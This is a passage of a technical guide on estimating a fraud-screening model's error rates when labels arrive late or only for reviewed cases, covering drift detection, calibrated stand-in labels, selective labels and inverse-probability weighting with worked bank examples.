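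A more ambitious remedy is to model the delay. If F(a) is the share of missed frauds that cardholders dispute within a days, the bank can estimate the total number of missed frauds among payments a days old by dividing the disputes so far by F(a). With F(10) = 0.5, ten disputes among ten-day-old payments give an estimate of 10/0.5 = 20 missed frauds. The estimate is noisier for more recent payments. With F(5) = 0.25, each dispute among five-day-old payments counts as four missed frauds, so an estimate of 20 has a standard error of about 9, twice that of a complete count.

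Delayed-feedback models apply the same idea to individual cases. They are common in online advertising, where a purchase may follow a click by days. Let q be the probability that a cleared payment is fraudulent, given its inputs. A payment that is still undisputed after a days has a remaining probability of fraud of

q(1 − F(a))/(1 − qF(a)).

This probability equals q at first and shrinks to zero as the deadline approaches. In the model, a day without a dispute is therefore weak evidence that the payment was legitimate, and a month without one is strong evidence. The model estimates q and F together from the disputes and the time since each undisputed payment.

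All of this assumes that F stays the same, and the bank can measure F fully only on payments that are at least 30 days old. If a new app prompts customers to dispute 80% of missed frauds within ten days instead of half, 20 missed frauds produce 16 early disputes. Dividing by the old 0.5 gives an estimate of 32, so the screener appears to have got worse. The error is more dangerous if thieves switch to small monthly charges that few people notice quickly, because early disputes become rarer and the corrected record improves while the screener misses more fraud.

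### What can show before the labels arrive

Until labels arrive, the bank sees only the inputs and the screener's predictions. Žliobaitė (2010), in *Change with Delayed Labeling*, examined which changes are detectable in that situation. Alencar, Cassales and colleagues (2026), in *Concept drift detection in delayed and partially labeled data streams*, summarise the answer that a change in the mix of inputs, P(X), is observable whether or not P(Y|X), the way outcomes depend on inputs, also changes, but a change in P(Y|X) alone is not.

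Krempl and Spiliopoulou (2013), in *Learning from Evolving Feature and Label Streams*, state that unlabelled data can reveal concept drift only if the change in P(X) is related to the change in P(Y|X). Otherwise the monitor misses the drift or raises a false alarm. For example, a bank will see payments to an unfamiliar merchant both when thieves start using stolen cards at a new parcel shop and when a popular new supermarket opens. The bank would be right to suspect fraud only in the first case.

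For rare events, even a related change may be too small to notice. Suppose the 30 additional frauds that the screener misses each day look like supermarket purchases, which normally number 1,000 a day. The frauds raise that number by 3%, about as much as it varies by chance from day to day.

### Drift detectors with late labels

Alencar and colleagues tested how well drift detectors work when labels arrive late. They generated seven artificial streams of 100,000 cases, each with changes after 20,000, 40,000, 60,000 and 80,000 cases. The changes were either abrupt or spread over 500 cases. Labels arrived between 1,000 and 10,000 cases late, and each set-up ran 30 times with 16 detector configurations. They used a Hoeffding tree as the classifier and restarted it from scratch after every alarm.

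The table gives medians for one of the streams, Mixed, which has abrupt changes and labels that arrive 10,000 cases late. DDM and ADWIN are the alarms described earlier. HDDM-W, STEPD and ECDD also monitor the classifier's errors, and the Wilcoxon test compares samples of ten cases.

| Detector | Alarms (four real changes) | Reported detection delay, in cases |
|---|---|---|
| HDDM-W | 4 | 10,011 |
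| ADWIN | 4 | 10,032 |
| DDM | 4 | 10,074 |
| STEPD | 34 | 153 |
| ECDD | about 120 | 13 |
| Wilcoxon test | 2,447 | 0.04 |

The first three detectors found all four changes, typically without a false alarm, and needed at most 74 cases beyond the label delay, so nearly all of the lag came from the labels. The short delays at the bottom of the table come from detectors that raise alarms so often that one always falls shortly after a change. Those early alarms can't be caused by the change, because the detectors track errors and no label from after a change can arrive within 10,000 cases.

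The Mixed stream is a favourable case because the classifier's errors rise sharply there. On the Waveform stream, DDM and ADWIN each detected none of the four changes in their median run.

Monitoring without labels did not give early warning either. One such method, Studd, trains a second model to imitate the classifier and raises an alarm when their predictions start to differ. With abrupt changes and the longest delay, its median number of correct detections was zero on five of the seven streams. On the other two, its detections came more than 10,000 cases after the change, when labels from the new conditions were already arriving.

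Late labels also slow the classifier's recovery. In a demonstration with ADWIN on a stream with four abrupt changes, the Hoeffding tree was 81.12% accurate with immediate labels and 66.33% accurate with delayed ones.

### From the alarm to a new model

The old screener keeps missing extra frauds after the alarm, until the bank replaces it. If the bank detects the fall in recall on day 31, trains a new model the same day and spends 28 days checking it, the old screener stays in use until day 59. By then it has missed 1,770 extra frauds, almost half of them during the checks.

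The new model may not be much better, because on day 31 the bank has labels for only one day of payments from after the change, with about 100 frauds. The most recent labelled data therefore still comes mostly from the old conditions, a problem that Krempl and Spiliopoulou point out. They also warn against simply adding the newer unlabelled cases through semi-supervised learning, because the labels and the new inputs then come from different distributions. If the bank waited another week, it would have 700 more labelled frauds but would miss 210 extra frauds in the meantime.

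*On the impact of industrial delays when mitigating distribution drifts* measures the effect of label and deployment delays at BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg. Labels there typically take ten days to arrive, and deploying a new model takes 28. The data consist of 1,093,587 transactions over 5.6 years, and a model classifies each one as accepted or refused. The researchers could not use the bank's live model, so they built a similar random forest, trained it on 400,000 transactions and compared 16 ways of deciding when to retrain it.

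They scored the models with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. It is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one no better than chance. The invented screener scores 0.65 on an ordinary day. The best retraining schedule without delays reached an MCC of 0.5909, and the best with the real delays reached 0.5871.

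The difference of 0.0038 is small, but by the researchers' conversion it amounts to about 1,100 transactions. They state in their abstract that ignoring delays overestimates the detectors' ability to mitigate drift by up to 39.86%. This figure probably refers to the improvement over a model that is never retrained, which was only about 0.01 to begin with. It can't refer to the MCC itself, which changed by less than 1%.

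The delays also changed which methods were worth using. The researchers looked for settings that no other setting beat on both accuracy and number of retrainings. HDDM-W had two such settings without delays and 17 with them, while the detector KSWIN, when monitoring classification errors, had one without delays and none with them. A bank that tests detectors with immediate labels may therefore choose the wrong one. With delays, HDDM-W did better with 32 retrainings than the best fixed timetable did with 136, but a fixed timetable worked best when at most seven retrainings were allowed.

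On the Electricity data, with the same delays of ten and 28 days, no retraining schedule did better than keeping the original model, presumably because prices had changed by the time each new model came into use. When labels took one day and deployment took nine, retraining helped again, but only for schedules that retrained at least 12 times.

Delay also weakens the case for models that learn from each label as soon as it arrives. Amekoe and colleagues compared such models with ones retrained in batches, using about 6.5 million bank transfers and five artificial streams of a million cases each. Batch models such as XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, predicted more accurately. The comparison doesn't show how much of their lead is due to delay, because Amekoe and colleagues also tuned the models' settings more thoroughly than earlier studies had.

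## Can the wait for labels be filled with estimates?

The bank may wait up to 30 days for a payment's label, but it has the screener's computed probability of fraud as soon as the payment comes in. If these probabilities are right on average, the bank can use them to calculate how often the screener should be wrong. Several methods use the probabilities, or the inputs behind them, to estimate a provisional error rate until the labels arrive. These methods can work while the relationship between the inputs and fraud stays the same, but they can miss the changes that make a fraud model obsolete.

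### Errors implied by the model's probabilities

If the model's probabilities are calibrated, a payment that it clears at a 15% probability of fraud has a 15% chance of being a missed fraud. One that it flags at 70% has a 30% chance of being a false alarm. For a model that always chooses the likelier class, the chance of a mistake is 1 − max(p, 1 − p), where p is the probability of fraud. The expected error over n cases is the average of these chances:

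(1/n) × [sum of 1 − max(pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ)].

Here is the calculation for five payments, before and after a new scam:

| Payment | Model's probability of fraud | Decision | Chance of a mistake | Chance of a mistake after the scam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | Cleared | 1% | 1% |
| B | 4% | Cleared | 4% | 4% |
| C | 15% | Cleared | 15% | 80% |
| D | 70% | Flagged | 30% | 30% |
| E | 90% | Flagged | 10% | 10% |
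| Average | | | 12% | 25% |

Payment C is a small fee for redelivering a parcel. Fraudsters start charging the same fee, and soon 80% of such payments are fraudulent. The payment looks the same as before, so the model still gives it a 15% chance of fraud. The estimated error therefore stays at 12%, while the true expected error more than doubles.

*Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) extends the calculation to precision, recall and F1. The expected number of caught frauds is the sum of p over the flagged payments, here 1.6, which leaves 0.4 expected false alarms. The expected number of missed frauds is the sum of p over the cleared payments, here 0.2. Estimated precision is therefore 80%, and estimated recall is 1.6/1.8, or 89%. These sums work for any decision threshold, whereas the formula with max(p, 1 − p)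 assumes a threshold of 50%. The bank needs a lower threshold because a missed fraud costs €100 and a false alarm €5, so it should flag every payment with p above about 5%.

Kivimäki and colleagues also compute the probability distribution of each measure. For the five payments, recall has a 78% chance of being exactly 100% and a 2% chance of being undefined because none of the payments is fraudulent, so the figure of 89% means little. They also prove that the mean probability among flagged cases is an unbiased estimate of precision. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues had studied the corresponding estimate of accuracy in *Confidence-Based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (2024). Both results require the probabilities to be calibrated on the cases the model is handling now.

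This condition is hard to meet for a rare class. On an ordinary day the bank's screener has a true recall of 80% and clears 9,850 payments, of which 20 are fraudulent. It should therefore give the cleared payments an average fraud probability of 0.2%. If the average is 0.1%, the bank will estimate 10 missed frauds and a recall of 89%. If it is 0.4%, the bank will estimate 39 missed frauds and a recall of 67%.

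### How probabilities lose their calibration

Raw model scores are rarely good enough for these estimates. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes the scores as well known to be overconfident. Operators therefore usually apply a calibration map, a function fitted on labelled cases that converts each score into an observed frequency. A single map for all cases can still be wrong for a rare class, so the paper adds class-specific parameters for medical images, where the diseased class is often small. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) fits a separate map for each verdict of a safety classifier, and the bank could do the same for flagged and cleared payments.

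All these maps come from old labels, and a change in the mix of cases can invalidate them even if the risk of each kind of case stays the same. Suppose that half the payments with a score of 10% are online and half are in-store, and that 15% of the online ones and 5% of the in-store ones are fraudulent. The score is calibrated because the average is 10%. If the online share of these payments grows to 90%, the true fraud rate at that score rises to 14%.

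Labelled payments from before such a shift are still useful, because P(Y|X) hasn't changed. The bank only has to adjust how much each kind of payment counts. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that adapts the calibration to the new inputs. No such adjustment would have helped with payment C, because every old label for it came from before the scam.

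### Stand-in labels

Prati and de Faria build the estimates into the error record itself. Until a payment's true label arrives, they use a stand-in label, which is the payment's calibrated probability of fraud. At the bank, the procedure would have five steps:

1. When a payment comes in, the bank converts the screener's score into a calibrated probability, using a map fitted on the labels that have arrived so far.
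2. It splits the payment between two of the four running counts. A payment cleared at 15% adds 0.15 to the missed frauds and 0.85 to the correctly cleared payments.
3. It stores the stand-in with the pending case.
4. With each later payment, it multiplies all the counts by the fading factor α.
5. When the true label arrives, it subtracts the stored stand-in at its faded weight and adds the true label at the same weight.

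If the label arrives 1,000 payments later and α = 0.9999, the payment's weight has fallen to 0.905. If the payment was fraudulent, the bank moves 0.85 × 0.905, or 0.77, from the count of correctly cleared payments to the count of missed frauds. If it was legitimate, the bank moves 0.14 the other way. The bank must subtract the stand-in it stored, because subtracting a newly computed probability would leave an error in the counts.

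The difference between the complete counts and the estimated ones is the sum, over all cases without a label, of

weight × (true label − stand-in).

This is zero on average if the stand-ins are calibrated and if, among payments with the same score and decision, the arrival of a label does not depend on the outcome.

The simulation from the previous section in which labels arrived about 25 cases late came close to meeting both. With stand-ins, the bias in recall stayed below 0.01, and its standard deviation between runs fell from 0.052 to 0.037, about as much as one would expect from doubling the number of cases.

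On the Airlines data, an uncalibrated Hoeffding tree predicted flight delays with a mean confidence of 0.728 but was right only 63.8% of the time. Using its raw probabilities in place of the missing labels gave an accuracy estimate nine points higher than the naive estimate, which uses only verified flights. That difference almost exactly matches the tree's overconfidence. Prati and de Faria then applied Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from scores to observed outcomes, and updated the curve with each new label. The overconfidence disappeared, and the two estimates came within two points of each other. They didn't compute the accuracy with all labels available immediately, so the experiment shows how much the two estimates differ, but not how biased either one is.

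### When stand-ins make the record worse

Even well-calibrated stand-ins can increase bias if the delay depends on the outcome. In the simulation described earlier, labels took about 60 cases to arrive for positives and about five for negatives. The naive recall had an average bias of −0.003, and using stand-ins changed that bias to +0.055.

The likely reason is that a long wait is evidence about the label. In that simulation, a case still unlabeled after 20 more have arrived is almost certainly positive, but its stand-in keeps the value it had when the case arrived. If the model called the case negative and gave it a 15% probability of being positive, it counts as 0.15 of a missed positive when it should count as nearly one. The total of missed positives is then too low, which makes the estimated recall too high. Updating the stand-in as the wait grows, as the delayed-feedback probability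 in the previous section does, could reduce this bias. Calibration maps have a related problem, because the labels available for fitting them over-represent the class that is confirmed first.

The worst result came from a stream of 284,807 card payments, of which 0.17% were fraudulent. Prati and de Faria simulated a bank that learns the outcome of every cleared payment but of only 10% of the flagged ones. When raw scores replaced the missing labels, the estimated F1 was 0.947, compared with a true F1 of 0.012 when all labels were available.

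The calculation was circular because the model had flagged every unlabeled payment for its high score, and the record then used the same scores as evidence that the flags were right. The scores were especially misleading because Prati and de Faria had oversampled frauds to about 30% of the training cases. The model flagged roughly a quarter of all payments, and almost all of those flags were false alarms.

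Calibration removes the worst errors in estimated F1 but doesn't make the estimate reliable. Platt scaling, a calibration method, brought the estimate down to 0.011, close to the true value. But when labels also arrived about 300 payments late, the F1 computed from the calibrated record was about two-thirds too low, on average over 15 runs.

### When the delay is longer than the memory

Labels that take 30 days arrive too late to affect a two-day window or a faded record with α = 0.9999, so they can't correct the estimates in either one.

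The record then consists of what Prati and de Faria call "the model's own calibrated belief", so it cannot include any actual mistakes. Labels still affect the record through the calibration map, but 30 days late. A fall in recall that leaves the inputs unchanged therefore stays hidden for as long as it would without the estimates.

Such a record can still be accurate while the probabilities are sound. In another of Prati and de Faria's simulations, the window covered 100 cases and labels took about 150 cases to arrive, so the window contained only estimates. The average bias in recall was only 0.008. This reflects how good the estimates were on that stream, and it doesn't show that the record would be accurate on a stream where they are bad.

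### A sequential alarm without labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas's test for harm, described earlier, guarantees a limit on false alarms but needs the true loss of each case. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the true losses with the output of a second model, which predicts from the inputs how wrong the first model is likely to be. Predicting errors can be easier than the original task. If the screener is good overall but poor at judging foreign hotel bookings, the second model only has to recognise those bookings.

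The second model doesn't need to predict the size of an error precisely either, as long as it can separate likely mistakes from the rest. For the bank, the method would work like this:

1. Train the error predictor on labelled payments that the screener has not trained on.
2. On other labelled payments, choose a cut-off above which the predictor selects a payment as a likely mistake. The cut-off should select as many real mistakes as possible while keeping false selections below, say, 20% of the total.
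3. After launch, track the share of payments that the predictor selects, with a confidence sequence to allow for repeated checking.
4. Subtract the share of false selections measured before launch. The remainder is a lower bound on the share of payments that the screener gets wrong.
5. Raise the alarm when this bound exceeds a reference value by more than the tolerated increase.

Suppose the predictor selected 0.50% of payments before launch, made up of 0.40% real mistakes and 0.10% false selections. It now selects 0.80%. After subtracting the 0.10% for false selections, at least 0.70% of payments should be mistakes, ignoring the margins for chance. Amoukou and colleagues offer two reference values. The stricter test compares the 0.70% with the screener's total error before launch, 0.90%, and raises no alarm. The more sensitive test compares it with the 0.40% that the predictor correctly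 selected, and raises an alarm. The more sensitive test performed better in their experiments, but it could also raise an alarm when the mistakes have only become easier to detect and the total error hasn't risen.

The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, such as 5%, as long as the share of false selections, averaged over the time since launch, never exceeds its level before launch. A popular new supermarket could break this condition if the predictor selects its payments as suspicious while the screener handles them correctly. The bank can't check for this without labels. Amoukou and colleagues acknowledge that the condition won't always hold exactly, but they found only small violations in realistic settings. Their theorem limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the test will detect a harmful change.

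In their largest set of experiments, they trained models on four data sets after removing most of the cases from one group, such as houses above the median age, and then gradually brought those cases back. The error predictors explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in the errors, but the method still detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Simply averaging the predicted errors detected 67% of the harmful shifts, and 41% of its alarms were false. These figures somewhat overstate how well both methods work, because a shift counted as harmful only if the same method would have detected it with true labels.

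Amoukou and colleagues ran a harder test on US census data. They trained a model for each state to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to other states and later years. Fewer than 2% of the method's alarms were false, but it detected only 48% of the harmful shifts. Averaging the predicted errors detected 1%. The experiments support using the method as an extra alarm, but a bank that relied on it alone could miss about half of the harmful shifts.

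### Why inputs alone cannot reveal every change

All of these methods share the blind spot mentioned in the previous section, a change in P(Y|X) alone, and better algorithms can't remove it. Consider any alarm that uses only the inputs and quantities computed from them, such as the screener's scores or the output of an error predictor. In one scenario nothing changes. In another, P(Y|X) changes on 1 June, but the inputs keep exactly the same distribution. The alarm receives statistically identical data in both scenarios, so

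P(alarm | concept drift) = P(alarm | no change).

If the alarm has a 5% chance of going off when nothing is wrong, it has the same 5% chance when the screener has started to miss half of all fraud. More payments don't help, because their distribution is the same in both cases.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) discusses two approaches that rely on concept drift leaving some trace in the inputs. One tracks how many cases lie close to the model's decision boundary, and the other tracks how often two classifiers disagree. Both assume that a change in P(Y|X) alters how the classifiers behave on new cases. Fraudsters have a strong incentive to violate that assumption by imitating ordinary purchases.

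Solozobov tested input-based monitoring on 590,540 online transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent, made over 182 days. The fraud model was a logistic regression trained on the first 30 days. Three proxies tracked changes in the model's scores, inputs and uncertainty. Solozobov combined these proxies with the age and completeness of the available labels into a score from 0 to 1, where a lower score means weaker evidence that the model can be trusted.

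Solozobov simulated three kinds of drift, each growing stronger over five monitoring windows. Covariate drift added noise to three inputs. Mixed drift added somewhat less noise and also flipped 3% to 30% of the labels. Concept drift relabelled a growing share of frauds as legitimate and left the inputs unchanged. A drift counted as detected if it lowered the score by more than 0.05 compared with the same window without drift.

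| Injected drift | Windows in which detected | Proxy-based score, last window | Model's true F1, last window |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.294 | 0.142 |
| Covariate | 5 of 5 | 0.105 | 0.123 |
| Mixed | 5 of 5 | 0.159 | 0.041 |
| Concept, inputs unchanged | 0 of 5 | 0.294 | 0.008 |

The bottom row illustrates the blind spot but isn't independent evidence for it. Its inputs were the same as in the run without drift, so the proxies had to give the same values. The drift also isn't pure concept drift in the everyday sense, because relabelling cut the share of fraud to 0.2%. If the relabelled frauds were chosen at random, recall would hardly have changed, and F1 would have fallen mainly because fraud became so rare.

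The perfect detection rates also call for some caution, because a live bank has no drift-free copy of the same month for comparison, and because the proxies were a poor guide to how much drift hurt the model. They gave a worse score to covariate drift than to mixed drift, although the model's F1 was three times as high under covariate drift. In the first window with covariate drift, F1 was 0.179, compared with 0.178 without any drift, so the proxies had detected a change that did not lower F1.

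### Using the estimates during the wait

Estimates are most useful when the bank knows that its mix of payments is changing and has reason to think that P(Y|X) is not. If it starts accepting customers from a neighbouring country, an alarm on the inputs will almost certainly go off, but the bank already knows that the inputs have changed. With a confidence-based estimate, it can judge whether to expect 22 missed frauds a day or 40, and add staff or adjust the threshold before the first disputes arrive.

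A rise in the estimated error is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a flat estimate is much weaker evidence that the model is still performing well. Solozobov points out that confidence-based estimates typically overstate performance after concept drift, when the operator most needs an accurate figure.

The dashboard should keep estimated and measured errors apart. Prati and de Faria recommend publishing the share of each figure that comes from verified cases. They also use only verified cases to decide whether recall is defined. Estimated labels give every payment a small probability of fraud, so including them could produce a precise-looking recall for a window with no confirmed fraud.

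The bank should also save each day's estimate and compare it with the labels a month later. Suppose the screener's probabilities for the payments cleared on 1 June add up to 20 missed frauds, and the labels show 50. The standard error of the forecast is about 4.5, so the gap is too large to be chance. If the mix of payments had only become harder to classify, the estimate should have risen too, provided the probabilities were well calibrated across different kinds of payment. The gap therefore suggests that P(Y|X) has changed, and the bank can use it to judge how far to trust the current estimate.

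To learn of such a change sooner, the bank needs some true labels sooner. Solozobov advises checking against true labels at intervals shorter than the longest time the operator can tolerate undetected drift, and requesting quick labels for some recent decisions when the proxies disagree. The bank could phone a random sample of customers about payments it has just cleared. If recall had fallen from 80% to 50%, the bank would find about five missed frauds in 1,000 calls instead of two, a difference that could easily be chance. In 4,000 calls it would find about 20 instead of eight, which would be good evidence of the problem within days.

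## What happens when only some cases are ever reviewed?

Many operators never get labels for a large share of their cases. Suppose the bank blocks every payment its screener flags. No cardholder disputes a blocked payment, so the bank learns whether it was fraudulent only if staff phone the cardholder. They have time to do this for 10% of the flagged payments, chosen at random. Every cleared payment still gets its label within 30 days. On an average day, the staff review 15 of the 150 flagged payments and find 8 frauds and 7 false alarms.

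| | True figures | Naive record | Reviewed flags counted ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught frauds | 80 | 8 | 80 |
| False alarms | 70 | 7 | 70 |
| Missed frauds | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Correctly cleared | 9,830 | 9,830 | 9,830 |
| Error | 0.90% | 0.27% | 0.90% |
| Recall | 80% | 29% | 80% |
| Specificity | 99.3% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Precision | 53% | 53% | 53% |

The naive record contains 28 frauds, of which the screener caught 8, so recall appears to be 8/28, or 29%. The error rate appears to be 27/9,865, or 0.27%. The screener therefore seems to miss most fraud, yet the record includes less than a third of its actual mistakes. Naive recall also depends on staffing. If half the reviewers are ill and only 5% of flags are reviewed, it falls to 4/24, or 17%, even though the screener hasn't changed.

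The bank can recover the true figures by counting each reviewed flag ten times, because each one stands for ten flags. Precision needs no correction because it involves only flagged payments, which all had the same chance of review.

### Why a label is missing

If the bank instead reviewed a random 10% of all payments, regardless of the screener's decision, the naive record would be noisier but right on average. Statisticians call such labels "missing completely at random". When the chance of a label depends only on things the bank has logged, such as the screener's decision, they call the labels "missing at random", even though the gaps are systematic. The bank can correct for the gaps because it knows how the chance of a label varies.

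It can't do so when the chance of review depends on facts outside the log. Suppose the staff choose which flags to review, and they remember which customers have recently called about a lost phone. As a result, they review 30% of the flagged frauds but 5% of the flagged legitimate payments, or 24 frauds and 3.5 false alarms on an average day. The log shows only that they reviewed 27.5 of 150 flags, so the bank would count each reviewed flag about 5.5 times. It would estimate a precision of 87% instead of 53%, and a recall of 87% instead of 80%.

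*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) simulates how the reason for missing labels affects different measures. The simulated model was perfectly calibrated, and its true recall, specificity and precision were all 75%. When cases near the decision boundary were more likely to have labels, all three measures appeared to be 63%. When easy cases were more likely to have labels, all three appeared to be 85%. The calibration plots were correct in both simulations, because P(Y|X) is the same for labelled and unlabelled cases when only the inputs affect which cases are labelled.

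The pattern reversed when the true label affected which cases were selected. When one class was twice as likely to be labelled as the other, recall and specificity were correct, but precision appeared to be 61% or 86%, depending on which class was labelled more often, and the model looked miscalibrated. Good calibration on the labelled cases is therefore not evidence that recall computed from them is correct.

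### Biopsies and bail hearings

Medicine met this problem long before machine learning did. Doctors send patients with a suspicious scan for a biopsy and mostly leave the others alone, so a study that uses only biopsied patients misjudges the scan. This is called verification bias. A hypothetical screening programme in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* shows how large it can be:

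| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the biopsied patients, the scan has a recall of 50/55, or 91%, and a specificity of 35/60, or 58%. In 1983, Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a method to correct for the missing biopsies. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes the method as applying the disease rates among verified patients to the unverified ones. Two-thirds of the biopsied patients with abnormal scans had cancer, which gives an estimate of about 67 cancers among all 100 patients with abnormal scans. One in eight of the biopsied patients with normal scans had cancer, which gives an estimate of 50 among all 400 with normal scans. The corrected recall is 67/117, or 57%, and the corrected specificity is 91%. The uncorrected figures therefore understate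 how many cancers the scan misses and overstate how often it raises false alarms.

The correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, doctors' choice of whom to biopsy did not depend on anything else related to cancer. It also depends heavily on the five cancers found after normal scans, because each counts ten times. With four, the corrected recall would be 63%. Such corrections are inadequate when there are few false negatives, according to the simulation study's full title.

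Researchers often overlooked verification bias. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, Greenes and Begg found it unrecognised in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, and a later review found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

Labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) brought the issue to machine learning in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases the defendant. Lenders have the same difficulty because rejected applicants have no loan to repay. In *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) warn that evaluating a credit model only on accepted applicants may be very misleading. Lenders often use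 "reject inference", which estimates the missing outcomes of rejected applicants and so has the weaknesses of stand-in labels.

Judges may also act on things that no file records, such as a defendant's behaviour in court. Lakkaraju and colleagues' answer, called contraction, uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. It requires that the court assign defendants to judges at random. The method works like this:

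1. Take the most lenient judge. Suppose this judge released 900 of 1,000 defendants, of whom 150 failed to return.
2. Choose a stricter release rate to test, such as 70%.
3. Rank the 900 released defendants by the model's risk score and remove the 200 with the highest scores.
4. Count the failures among the remaining 700. If there are 60, the model's failure rate is 60 per 1,000 defendants, or 6%.
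5. Compare this with a judge who really released 70%. If 90 of that judge's 1,000 defendants failed to return, the model would have done better at the same release rate.

The method's main attraction is that it uses only observed outcomes. But it cannot test a release rate above 90%, and it works poorly if the lenient judge has handled few cases. It also assumes that the model would have detained the same 100 defendants. If the model would have released some of them, nobody knows how they would have behaved.

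Without that last assumption, we can still calculate a range. If the lenient judge had released everyone, between 150 and 250 of the 1,000 would have failed to return, depending on how many of the 100 kept in jail would have done so. The stricter judge's figures give a range of 90 to 390. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) proves that, for otherwise similar cases, the most lenient decision-maker gives the best lower bound.

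*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also derives only ranges when the decision-maker sees information that is not in the log. It gets a single figure by assuming that labels are missing at random given the logged data and that every kind of case has some chance of being labeled. A bank can guarantee both conditions by drawing its own random sample of flags, but a court that studies old bail decisions has to assume them.

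### Inverse-probability weighting

The bank's factor of ten is an example of inverse-probability weighting. Let πᵢ be the probability that payment i gets a label, and let Rᵢ be 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. To count caught frauds, let zᵢ be 1 if the payment is a caught fraud and 0 otherwise. The estimated number is

sum of Rᵢzᵢ/πᵢ over all payments.

A labelled payment contributes zᵢ/πᵢ and an unlabelled one contributes nothing, so the expected contribution is πᵢ × zᵢ/πᵢ = zᵢ, and the total is right on average. The bank estimates false alarms, missed frauds and correct clearances in the same way, then computes recall and the other measures from the four totals. Cleared payments have πᵢ = 1, so each counts once. The Begg–Greenes correction gives the same result as weighting the patients by 100/75 and 400/40.

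The cancellation fails when πᵢ is zero. Suppose the bank automatically blocks all payments from cards reported stolen and never reviews them. No weight can make up for payments that are never sampled, so the weighted record would describe the screener only on the remaining payments, with no sign that any were missing. If the bank reviewed no flags at all, anywhere from none to all of the 150 flags could be frauds, so the data would be consistent with a recall anywhere from 0% to 88%.

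De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that where experts make the decisions, it is normal for some cases to have no chance of getting a label. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail, so nobody observes how they would behave if released. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose accepting the experts' verdict as the label wherever the experts almost always agree, and using weights elsewhere. They tested this on a child-maltreatment hotline's records of the first call about each of 47,305 children. An outcome is known only if a call worker opens an investigation. On the real data, the method made little difference to measured performance. In a version with partly artificial labels, a model trained only on investigated calls had serious weaknesses, which became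 visible only when the evaluation included the calls that workers had confidently dismissed. The method relies on the experts being right when they agree, but they may share a prejudice.

Weighting also adds noise. Each caught fraud adds (1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ to the variance of the estimated total, or 9 when the review rate πᵢ is 10%. The day's 80 caught frauds therefore give a variance of 720, so the estimate of 80 has a standard error of 27. At a review rate of 1%, the standard error would be 89, more than the total being estimated.

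The bank can reduce the noise without reviewing more flags. If a computer makes a separate random choice for each flag, the number of reviews varies from day to day, and so does the estimate. Drawing exactly 15 of the day's 150 flags removes this variation and lowers the standard error from 27 to 18.

### Weights against stand-ins

The bank can also use the calibrated probability of fraud as a stand-in label for each unreviewed flag. Prati and de Faria compared the two methods in 200 simulated streams that resembled the bank's situation, with labels for every cleared case and some of the flagged ones. The table shows the average bias in recall, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

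| Method | 10% of flags reviewed | 30% of flagged positives and 5% of flagged negatives reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | −0.434 (0.062) | −0.277 (0.050) |
| Weighted by the true review probability | −0.030 (0.141) | −0.006 (0.069) |
| Weighted by a probability based on the decision only | – | +0.227 (0.056) |
| Calibrated stand-ins | +0.013 (0.025) | +0.031 (0.024) |

When the reviewers picked flags at random, both repairs removed nearly all of the bias, but the weighted estimate varied more than five times as much between runs as the other. Its remaining bias of −0.030 probably comes from this noise, because overestimating the number of caught frauds raises recall less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers recall. With the bank's figures, a count that is 27 too high would give a recall of 84%, and one that is 27 too low would give 73%.

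In the right-hand column, whether a case was reviewed depended on its true label, as it did when the bank's staff chose the flags. Weights that didn't account for this dependence turned a large underestimate into an overestimate of almost the same size. Using the true review probabilities would have corrected the error, but they are known only in a simulation.

The stand-ins did worse on real data, although they look clearly best here. On the stream of 284,807 card payments, again with 10% of flags reviewed, the naive recall was about 0.42 too low. Stand-ins reduced the bias to −0.010 when labels came at once, but only to −0.14 when labels came about 300 payments late. Weighting stayed within 0.005 of the true recall in both cases. On a data set for detecting attacks in network traffic, stand-ins got recall right but put specificity 0.07 too low and precision 0.09 too low. In one run that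 Prati and de Faria examined more closely, the stand-ins gave the unreviewed flags an average attack probability of 86%, but 96% of those flags were attacks.

Weighting worked so well on the card payments partly because the record was cumulative. With a fading factor of 0.999 instead, the record's memory covered fewer than two frauds on average, and the weighted recall was 0.29 too low, with a standard deviation of 0.41. An operator who relies on weights therefore needs a record with a longer memory than an operator whose labels are complete.

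### Two clinical examples

Corbin and colleagues also studied a case in which a model's record looks worse the better the model works. They trained three models on records from Stanford's hospitals to predict the results of common laboratory tests. The models would alert doctors when a result was so predictable that the test was unnecessary. If doctors follow this advice, the easiest cases never get a label, and the record contains mostly hard ones.

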